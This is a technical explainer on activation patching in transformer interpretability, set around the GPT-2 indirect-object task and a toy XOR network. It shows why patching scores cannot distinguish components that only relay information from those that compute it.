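# Information carriers and computing components in activation patching results

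## Transformers, activation patching and mediated effects

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network an output depends on. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It is mainly used on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and remains a standard tool. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes it available in a web browser to people with no training in the field.

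In one example, a model processes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A researcher copies the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the copied state affected the prediction, but not what information the state contained. It may have contained the identity of the building, from which later layers worked out the city, or it may have already contained the city.

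### The residual stream and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The heads and MLPs are the model's components. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position i in layer l as

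hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP.

Both kinds of component only add to the stream, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all components up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. A state deep in the network therefore contains much that the layers just before it did not produce.

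The MLP at position i takes in only the stream at that position. Attention also takes in the streams at all earlier positions, so it is the only component that can move information from one token to another, and it can only move it forwards through the text. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

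A single head has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues separate by writing its output at position i as

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention that position i gives to position j, and the shares add up to one. The matrix W, the value-output part, determines what the head copies from position j and in what form it adds the copy at position i. The query-key part determines the attention weights. The head forms a query vector from position i and a key vector from each candidate position j, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight.

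An earlier component can influence a later head in two ways. It can supply the content that the head copies, or it can alter a query or a key and so change which position the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which they record the attention weights on one run and hold them fixed on a second. Each head then only copies through a fixed matrix, so in a one-layer model without MLPs the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

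### The indirect-object task

Many patching studies use the same test sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this right simply by outputting the name that occurs only once.

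Four positions matter:

- IO is the indirect object, "Mary".
- S1 is the first occurrence of the subject, "John".
- S2 is the second occurrence of "John".
- END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Since MLPs cannot move information between positions, at least one attention head has to bring the name from IO to END. The model also has to represent the fact that "John" is repeated, which no single position contains at the start. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this computation to a circuit of 26 heads.

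Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words compete with both names. The logit difference is unaffected by that competition, or by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general expectation of a name at this point. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over raw probability because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

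### A patching experiment step by step

1. Choose a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, a version changed so that the answer differs. Zhang and Nanda replace the name at S2 with the name at IO, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is now "John". (Another method adds random noise to the token vectors instead.)
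2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counting "Mary" as the right answer.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the state with the saved clean one. Everything downstream then runs as usual on the altered state.
5. Read off the new logit difference, and repeat for every place of interest.

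The patching effect puts the result on a common scale:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 2.1. The effect is 5.6 / 7, or 0.8, so copying that one state closed 80% of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. Middling scores need careful interpretation with a mirror-image pair like this one, because a patch that only erased all information about both names would bring the logit difference to zero and score 0.5 without passing on anything about Mary.

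Activation patching can overwrite the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of a single head or MLP. Overwriting the stream replaces the whole sum of what earlier layers have added there, whereas overwriting a head's output replaces only one term added to the stream.

Patching can only reveal states that differ between the two runs, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of where to patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that depend on the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that depend on the language and may not affect recall of the fact.

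The same holds for the indirect-object task. Changing only the name at S2 alters both which name is the answer and whether the answer came first or second in the sentence. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes which name is the answer but keeps the answer in first place. Patching would reveal a state that encodes "the first of the two names" under the first corruption but not under the second. Both prompts in such comparisons are intact sentences, so "donor run" and "recipient run" are more natural terms than "clean run" and "corrupted run".

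### Denoising and noising

The steps above copy a clean state into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. This tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted state into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour degrades, which tests whether the clean state is necessary. The two tests are not interchangeable, and Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that they can give opposite results.

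Suppose that two components A and B feed a third, C, and that only C affects the output. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B is still off, while noising A alone destroys the behaviour. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising A restores everything, and noising A does no damage because B is still on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute separately and their contributions sum. With two equal inputs and an output that runs from 0 to 1, the results are:

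| Gate | Restored by denoising A | Lost by noising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ½ | ½ |

Heimersheim and Nanda also illustrate an AND gate in a transformer with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising shows that the two word vectors, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising one place at a time identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean output doesn't recover "Prize" while "Peace" is still corrupted, but the neuron's saved value already reflects clean versions of everything before it.

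Real models appear to contain all three gates. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the connections that matter for the indirect-object task, once by noising and once by denoising. They classed connections revealed only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as ADDER. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output shifted. Removing two connections into an AND gate shifted the output about as much as removing one. Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect, while removing a second connection into an ADDER gate added a lot to the shift.

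Some of this follows from how the connections were sorted, since a connection is put in the OR class because noising it alone had little effect. Comparing one removal with two is more informative. The sorting also depends on the two searches keeping about the same number of connections; otherwise some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. With that caveat, the classes fit what the heads do. AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which can substitute for one another.

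Most automated circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to miss some or all of the components that can substitute for one another. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of localisation during post-training, combines noising and denoising for this reason.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

The theory behind patching comes from statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is therefore a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome. The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating. The indirect effect is the change in outcome if a doctor withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. The direct effect is the change in outcome if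 the doctor gives the drug but holds aspirin at its untreated level.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one neuron or attention head to the value it takes under "man". To measure the direct effect, they used "man" in the prompt and held the neuron or head at its "nurse" value. In principle, any internal node can be the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises its survey of interpretability research by the choice of mediator, from single neurons to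 whole layers.

For patching, write Y(p, s) for the output on prompt p when the chosen state has the value that it takes on prompt s. Then:

- total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Denoising measures the indirect effect, and dividing this by the total effect gives the patching effect defined earlier. The damage from noising is Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), which equals the total effect minus the direct effect.

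In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so noising and denoising give the same number. Pearl showed that the effects need not add up in general, as the two gates illustrate. With A as the mediator in the AND gate, the direct and indirect effects are both 0 although the total is 1, because the output changes only when both inputs change. In the OR gate, both effects are 1, so their sum counts the same effect twice. How far real models depart from additivity has to be measured. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two effects summed to roughly the total in their gender-bias data, since the model was nonlinear.

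The definitions above treat the change of prompt as the cause, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms total, direct and indirect effect with a component as the cause. A component's total effect is then everything that follows from changing its output. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the model's output without passing through later components, and its indirect effect is the rest. What Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect of a state therefore corresponds to what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of a component.

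Even in the second sense, the meaning of "direct" depends on which later components a study excludes. McGrath and colleagues exclude all of them. Wang and colleagues exclude later attention heads but let the effect pass through MLPs, so if a later MLP amplifies what a head has written, they, unlike McGrath and colleagues, count the amplification as part of the head's direct effect.

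## Why a relay scores as high as the component that computes

A relay is a state or component that passes on a variable already present in one of its inputs. A computing component outputs a variable that no single input contained. Activation patching can give both a score of 100%. The tie follows from the definition of the score, so a better metric won't remove it.

### The bottleneck argument

For any chosen state, call everything that reaches the output without passing through it the bypass. If the state is the residual stream at one position, the bypass is the streams at the other positions. If the state is a single head's output, the bypass also includes the rest of the stream at the position where the head writes. The argument has three premises:

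1. The chosen state and the bypass together determine the output.
2. The clean and corrupted prompts differ in one variable.
3. That variable affects the output only through the chosen state, so exchanging the clean bypass for the corrupted one makes no difference to the output.

Patching produces a run with the clean state and the corrupted bypass. By premise 3, the corrupted bypass has the same effect as the clean one, and by premise 1, nothing else affects the output. The patched run therefore gives the clean output, that is, Y(corrupted, clean) = Y(clean, clean). The numerator and denominator of the patching effect are equal, so the score is 100%.

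None of these steps depends on how the state got its clean value. The component that wrote it may have computed the variable or copied it from another token. If the variable passes through several bottlenecks in a row, each scores 100%.

A recent decomposition gives the same result. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction

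where the interaction measures how far the effect of the chosen state depends on what the bypass carries at the time. The interaction is 1 for the AND gate described earlier and −1 for the OR gate. If the change of prompt leaves the bypass unaffected, the interaction is zero. The direct effect is zero as well, because it is the effect of changing the bypass alone. That leaves the indirect effect, which is what denoising measures, equal to the total.

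Two states meet the premises by construction. If the prompts differ in a single token, all the difference starts in that token's embedding. It all ends up in the final state at the last position, because the model computes the logits from that state. Both states therefore score 100% in any model on any task, even though one comes before all of the model's layers and the other after them. Nanda calls both results obvious in *Attribution Patching*.

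A state can score 100% without being a bottleneck. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows this for a model in which the contributions of several carriers add up to one number that selects the output. Patching one carrier shifts that number by an amount that doesn't depend on the other carriers. If the shift exceeds the recipient run's margin, the output flips. With ten carriers that are each strong enough, patching any one of them flips the output, even though none is a bottleneck.

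Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence in the indirect-object task. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but putting its corrupted output into a clean run lowered it by only 0.29, which suggests that other parts of the model largely make up for the loss.

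Patching in both directions therefore helps identify true bottlenecks, which score 100% under both noising and denoising. It does not distinguish a relay from a computing component, because a relay can also be a bottleneck.

### A toy network

A small invented network makes the tie concrete. It has three token positions and three components:

- Position 1 holds a bit a, and position 2 holds a bit b.
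- Head A copies a from position 1 to position 2.
- MLP M, at position 2, forms V = a XOR b, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.
- Head C copies V from position 2 to position 3, where the model makes its prediction.

The logit difference is +2 if V = 1 and −2 if V = 0. Two neurons are enough for M to compute V, because V = max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1). By design, M is the only component that computes anything, while A and C only copy.

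Take the clean prompt (a, b) = (1, 0) and the corrupted prompt (0, 0). The clean logit difference is +2 and the corrupted one −2, so the gap is 4. Patching one state at a time gives:

| State copied from the clean run | Clean value | V at position 3 after the patch | Logit difference | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a | a = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |
| Embedding of b | b = 0 | 0 | −2 | 0% |
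| Output of A | a = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |
| Output of M | V = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |
| Output of C | V = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |

Four states tie for the top score, but only one is the output of the component that computes V. Noising gives the same pattern, since patching the corrupted value of any of the four into the clean run changes the logit difference from +2 to −2.

Now change the other bit. The clean prompt is (0, 1) and the corrupted prompt is still (0, 0):

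| State copied from the clean run | Clean value | V at position 3 after the patch | Logit difference | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a | a = 0 | 0 | −2 | 0% |
| Embedding of b | b = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |
| Output of A | a = 0 | 0 | −2 | 0% |
| Output of M | V = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |
| Output of C | V = 1 | 1 | +2 | 100% |

The second pair of prompts shows that A carries information about a but not about b, whereas the outputs of M and C respond to both bits. However, M and C still have equal scores.

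Testing more pairs of runs will not separate M from C, because C's output always has the same value of V as M's. Copying either output from any donor run into any recipient run therefore leaves the donor's V at position 3. The embedding of a and the output of A get the same score for the same reason. To separate M from C, an experimenter has to make their values of V differ, for instance by holding one component fixed while changing the other's input.

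As Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress, the residual stream gives every component's output a bypass, so a single component in a trained network rarely meets premise 3 exactly. They examined 129 transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair they tested. In GPT-2 it was often large. A relay and the component that feeds it therefore tend to get similar but not identical scores in a trained network, and a small gap between them is weak evidence about which is which.

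### What researchers say patching shows

Researchers who develop patching methods are mostly careful to separate where a behaviour is located from what is computed there. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localization as finding the parts of a network that matter for a chosen behaviour, and adds that "it does not consider what computations they perform". The paper measures how much of a behaviour a chosen set of paths explains. The hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis also rules out many paths.

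Nanda makes the same point with the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream shows that the decisive information is at the second "John" in early layers and moves to the last token in layers 7 and 8. Nanda describes this as tracking which name is the second subject, "not what computation is done with that information". Researchers know from other evidence that the model detects the repeated name at the second "John" and then moves the result to the end. But Nanda points out that the patching result would fit equally well with a different algorithm, in which heads in layers 7 and 8 move the name "John" itself to the last token and later heads copy every earlier name except that one. The model would then check for repetition at the last token.

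*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes a patch as a test of whether the clean state carries the information that the corrupted run lost. Lincroft and colleagues describe it similarly, but they also conclude that if a patch has no effect, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That conclusion is too strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives several other explanations for a failed patch, including redundant circuits and a clean value that does not fit the corrupted context. The explanation is simpler in the toy network, where A scores 0% in the second table only because a is the same in both prompts. The network could not compute V without A.

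*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several kinds of evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. The replacement test gives the most direct evidence of what a component does. In the toy network, an experimenter could replace C with a plain copying operation without any loss, but a replacement for M would need to combine two bits.

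Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles most fully in *Weight Patching*. They say that activation patching finds where signals take effect while the model runs, including sites that only route or aggregate those signals. A module can therefore look critical even if its own parameters do not implement the capability.

### Working definitions

The definitions at the start of this section leave open what it means for an input to "contain" a variable and what counts as one input. The working definitions below specify both, though other choices would also be reasonable.

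Fix a set of prompts and a variable V that has a definite value on each of them. A component's inputs are the separate terms that it reads from the residual stream: a token's embedding, or the output of one earlier component at one position. A term contains V if a single linear function of that term, plus a constant, gives the value of V on every prompt in the set. Then:

- A component relays V if its output contains V, at least one of its inputs already contains V, and the output follows that input, so that changing V there changes V in the output.
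- A component computes V if its output contains V and none of its inputs contains V on its own.

The stream has to be split into terms because M reads only one vector, the stream at position 2, and that vector holds both bits, which together determine V before M has done anything. The functions are restricted to linear ones because every layer begins by applying a linear map to the stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe, so the next component can read a variable in linear form directly.

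Over all four combinations of a and b, the definitions classify the toy network's components as intended. The embedding of a does not contain V, because a = 0 occurs with both values of V, and the embedding of b does not contain V for the same reason. M's output contains V, so M computes it. C relays V, and A relays a.

On the two prompts of the first table, however, M counts as a relay. There b is always 0, so V equals a, and A's output already contains it. This classification is right for those prompts, since nothing in the two runs distinguishes M from a component that copies a. Adding the prompt (0, 1) changes the classification, because then neither bit alone determines V. Anyone who claims that a component computes something should therefore state which prompts the claim rests on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly argue that the choice of dataset is part of a behaviour's definition,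 and that an explanation that is accurate on one dataset does not in general carry over to another.

The classification also depends on the size of the parts. One of M's two neurons outputs a + b and the other outputs max(0, a + b − 1). Neither output contains V in the linear sense, so the MLP computes V even though neither neuron does alone.

A component counts as a relay only if its output follows its input, because a state can contain a variable that the model never uses. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in a different base. Linear functions of the internal states predicted the intermediate quantities of the textbook formula very well, but some of those quantities were almost as easy to predict from the same networks before any training. Darade and Thorat therefore ask whether the model uses a quantity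 to produce the answer, as well as whether the quantity is present.

The definitions above do not cover a component that receives a copy of V but does not use it, and instead works V out again from a and b. Such a component does not compute V as defined, because one of its inputs contains V. It does not relay V either, because its output does not depend on that input. Ruling out this case requires a separate experiment on each input.

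The underlying idea is older than transformer research. Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, divide what complex systems do with information into storage, transfer and modification. They count information as modified if it cannot be found in any single source examined alone, and they measure it as synergy. For two sources A₁ and A₂ and a result X,

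synergy = I(X; A₁, A₂) − I(X; A₁) − I(X; A₂) + redundancy

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and redundancy is the information about X that both sources provide. Suppose that a and b are independent fair coin flips. Each bit alone reveals nothing about V, and together they reveal all of it, so the synergy at M is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit. At C it is 0, since M's output alone reveals the whole bit.

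### Four hard cases

A component can read a variable in one format and write it in another. Lizier and colleagues do not count translating a single source as modification, which would make every such component a relay. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a reason to question this classification. Decrypting a message adds no information in the standard sense, because anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text. But a reader with limited computing power may be able to use only the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore measure usable information by how much an input improves the best prediction within a restricted family of predictors, and they show that processing can increase usable information.

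The working definitions use linear functions as that family, so whether a component relays or computes a variable depends on how it reformats it. A component that only rotates or rescales a variable relays it. This covers everything an attention head does to the content it copies once its attention weights are fixed. A non-linear change of format can produce a new variable. Suppose one direction in the stream encodes a digit from 0 to 9 by its length, and an MLP turns this into ten directions, one for each digit. The MLP relays the digit, which was already linearly readable, but computes the variable "the digit is 7", which was not. By the standard of Lizier and colleagues, the MLP modified nothing because there was only one source, so the two approaches disagree here.

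Amplification is easier to classify, but it can distort the scores. Suppose C's output contributes ±0.5 to the toy network's logit difference, and an added component E at position 3 reads C's output and contributes ±1.5 in the same direction. Patching E alone in the first experiment gives −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, which closes 75% of the gap. Yet E is a relay by the definitions, because it only enlarges a variable that C has delivered. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching whole components does not distinguish an amplifier from a component that the effect has to pass through. Path patching can distinguish them, because C also affects the output directly when E is an amplifier.

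A head that chooses what to copy is harder to classify as a relay or a computing component. For example, a head might read two bits, x₁ and x₂, and copy one of them depending on a third bit, s. The copied bit arrives unchanged, so in one sense the head is a pure relay, but no single input determines the selected bit's value. If all three bits are fair coin flips, s alone gives no information about the selected bit, x₁ and x₂ give about 0.19 bits each, and the three together give the full bit. The head therefore relays the content of the item it attends to and computes which content counts as the answer. The heads that bring the right name to the end of the sentence in the indirect-object task work this way. Nanda compares their attention to an AND of "John is duplicated" with the positions of the names.

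The definitions work least well when a variable forms gradually, as attributes of a subject appear to do over several layers. Suppose that the outputs of four successive MLPs each predict V correctly on 70% of prompts, while their sum predicts it on 95%. By the strict standard, neither the individual outputs nor their sum contains V. If the standard is lowered to 90%, the block of four counts as a computing component, provided that no input to the block reaches 90% alone, but the individual MLPs still have no label. In such cases, it may only be possible to say which range of layers computes V.

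### Whether the difference is only one of degree

These cases suggest the objection that perhaps all components transform their inputs to some extent, and "relay" and "computing component" only name the two ends of a scale.

Information theory partly supports the objection. A network cannot add to the information about V that the prompt already provides. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) argues that even in the XOR case, the synergistic bit is not new to the system, because the two sources together contained it from the start. On this view, M creates no information and only makes V easier to read, which is a matter of degree.

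The available measures are graded too. Lizier and colleagues applied theirs to cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own past and its two neighbours. They counted 0.81 bits of the information about a cell's next state as modified and 0.19 bits as unmodified under the chaotic rule 30, compared with 0.29 and 0.71 bits under the more orderly rule 54. For language models, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads from most synergistic to most redundant, and finds the most synergy in the middle layers and more redundancy in the early and late ones.

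One can reasonably accept the scale and keep the distinction, because M and C lie at opposite ends of the scale. If a and b are fair coin flips, the best linear prediction of V from a and b explains 0% of its variance, because neither bit correlates with V. The best linear prediction from M's output explains 100%, and C adds nothing. Usable information in the sense of Xu and colleagues therefore rises sharply at M and stays level at C, even though ordinary information does not rise at either.

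The two components also differ in what an engineer could achieve by changing them. An engineer who wants the network to output a AND b instead of a XOR b could do it by rewriting M. Rewriting C would not work as long as C reads only V, because V is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and AND has to give different outputs for those prompts. A researcher who edits C because it scored 100% is therefore working on the wrong component, however the two categories are defined.

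The objection holds for components in the middle of the scale, where researchers have to report an amount and the amount depends on the measure. The redundancy measure that Lizier and colleagues used has a known fault. When the result is just two independent source bits side by side, it gives one bit of redundancy, even though the sources share no information. The ranking of attention heads in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* has a different limitation, because it compares the activity of pairs of heads over time rather than a component's output with its own inputs. A highly ranked head may or may not compute anything in the sense defined above.

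## Patching one layer and position at a time

A patching sweep repeats the experiment at every layer and token position. Each time, the experimenter starts from an unaltered corrupted run, copies in the clean residual stream at one layer and position, and records the patching effect. The scores form a heat map of layers against token positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a 14-token prompt needs 168 patched runs.

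### Reading the grid

A high score in a cell means that patching in this one clean state is enough to restore the clean answer while the other positions at that layer keep their corrupted states. Cells before the first changed token always score 0 because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the two runs have identical states there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying all positions of a layer at once closes exactly 100% of the gap if the prompts line up token by token. The scores of single positions need not add up to 100%. One of their examples is a film review whose two versions differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching just one of these words at layer 2 has roughly half the effect of patching the entire layer. In Pythia-410m, patching both words at layers 14 and 15 closes slightly more than 120% of the gap.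 A mixture of clean and corrupted states can push the output further than the clean run does, so a score above 100% doesn't mean that a state holds more of the variable.

### The sweep on the indirect-object task

Nanda ran the sweep on GPT-2 small. The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with "Mary" as the right answer. The corrupted prompt had "Mary" in place of the second "John". Each patch overwrote the residual stream at one position at the start of a layer, before that layer's attention heads and MLP added to it.

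The effect is at S2, the second "John", in the early layers and moves to END, the final "to", in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). It skips the tokens in between, "gave", "the" and "bag". Both ends of this route were certain in advance, but the effect could have stopped at one of those tokens on the way or spread over many tokens.

Results from a single pair of prompts are noisy. GPT-2 small has a bias of about one logit toward "John" over "Mary" regardless of the sentence, which is a third of the total logit difference of about 3. Nanda therefore recommends averaging over prompt pairs, including pairs with the two names' roles swapped, so that the bias cancels.

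In other tasks, the information takes a less direct route. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote short Python functions in which the code contradicted a comment or the function name, and asked four models to predict the output. The patching effect appeared first at the changed code or wording, then at a few intermediate tokens in the middle layers, and finally at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Intermediate tokens like these are a natural place to look for computation, but the sweep alone does not show whether the model computes anything there.

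### A rival algorithm with the same heat map

Nanda interprets this sweep as tracking the information about which name is the second subject, not what the model does with it. The two algorithms from the previous section, compared in the table, would produce the same results.

| | Duplication detected at S2 | Duplication worked out at END |
|---|---|---|
| S2, before layer 7 | The model finds that "John" is a repeat | The model only holds the name "John" |
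| Heads in layers 7 and 8 | Move the finding to END | Move the name "John" to END |
| Later heads at END | Use the finding to pick the other name | Copy every earlier name except "John" |
| Sweep | S2, then END | S2, then END |

The sweep cannot distinguish the two algorithms because the state at S2 differs between the two runs under either one. Copying that state transfers whatever it contains, whether a bare name or a finished result, and the later layers complete the computation from there. The same is true at END. This matters for separating relays from computing components. The heads in layers 7 and 8 move information under both algorithms, but the variable "which name is repeated" exists before they act under the first algorithm and only after they act under the second.

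### Transport shows up, computation may not

The toy network from the previous section makes the general point. Head A copies bit a from position 1 to position 2, MLP M combines it there with bit b to form V = a XOR b, and head C copies V to position 3. With the clean prompt (1, 0) and the corrupted prompt (0, 0), a sweep of the residual stream gives:

| Stream patched | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
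|---|---|---|---|
| Before A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After A, before M | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After M, before C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The scores change when the relays A and C each act, but not when M does the network's only computation. Patching position 2 restores the answer both before M, when the position holds both bits, which are enough for M to produce V, and after M, when it holds V itself.

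Other prompts would not help, because the state before M always determines the state after it. In general, a shift in the score from one position to another shows that information has moved, but computation within a position can leave the residual stream's score unchanged. A long vertical stripe in a heat map, such as the one at S2 from layer 0 to layer 7, may therefore contain a lot of computation or none.

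A shift also does not prove that the responsible heads only move information, since a head that selects what to copy computes and moves information in the same step.

### Changing the counterfactual prompt

A different donor prompt can narrow down what a state contains. Take Nanda's clean prompt, in which "John" is the repeated name, as the recipient, and suppose that an experimenter replaces its state at END after layer 8. That state might hold only the repeated name, or only its place, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The two possibilities predict different answers for some donors:

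| Donor: names in the opening clause, then the repeated name | Answer if the state holds only the name | Answer if the state holds only the place |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, Mary | John | John |
| Mary and John, John | Mary | John |
| Mary and John, Mary | John | Mary |

Nanda's sweep uses the first donor, which cannot separate the two. The second donor can separate them because it shares the recipient's repeated name and right answer, so a patch that carries only the name should change nothing.

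Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, used pairs of this second kind in GPT-2 small. The ordinary patching effect is no use here, because both runs give the same answer and there is no gap to close. They measured instead how much of the recipient's logit difference the patch removes:

fractional decrease = 1 − LD_patched / LD_unpatched

A value of 0 means no change, and values above 100% mean that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Patching the whole stream at END after layer 8 gave 123.6% and reversed the model's preference on 54.8% of prompts. The state at END therefore encodes where the repeated name appears by the end of layer 8, because a model that had moved only the name "John" would not behave this way.

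This counts against the simplest version of the rival algorithm, but it does not show where the model worked out the place. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the same variable at earlier tokens by training a single direction to transfer it. They found almost nothing at any one token, and combining all 16 tokens before END at layer 7 changed only 3% of answers as intended. They conclude that the variable first emerges at layer 8, which appears to conflict with the usual account, in which the model detects the repetition at S2. However, a search for one direction can miss a variable that the model stores in several, so the result is weak evidence against S2.

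Corrupting a prompt with random noise is riskier than changing a name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the indirect-object task, where one head in layer 0 helps the model by attending from the second "John" (S2) to the first. Adding noise to the token vector at S2 put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The head's attention to the first "John" largely disappeared, and two of their three metrics classed the head as harmful. Swapping the name did not cause this reversal.

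### Finer grains

Smaller patches can show what happens inside a stripe.

| What the patch replaces | What the score can show |
|---|---|
| The stream at all positions of a layer | Nothing about location, since the score is always 100% |
| The stream at one position | Where the variable, or the material for it, is at that depth |
| The attention output or MLP output of one layer at one position | Whether the layer brought something in or produced it from what was there |
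| A single head or neuron | Which parts matter, if one part has enough effect alone |
| A direction within a state | In what form the model stores the variable, if it uses that direction |

Patching attention and MLP outputs separately is informative because an MLP reads only its own position. If an attention output scores high where the stream just before it scored low, the heads brought in the missing information. If an MLP output scores high where the stream already scored high, the MLP may have computed the variable, changed its format or amplified it. The patch does not distinguish these three possibilities, but it narrows a stripe of many layers to a few candidates. The first MLP in GPT-2 is an exception because it strongly influences the output regardless of the task, as Zhang and Nanda note.

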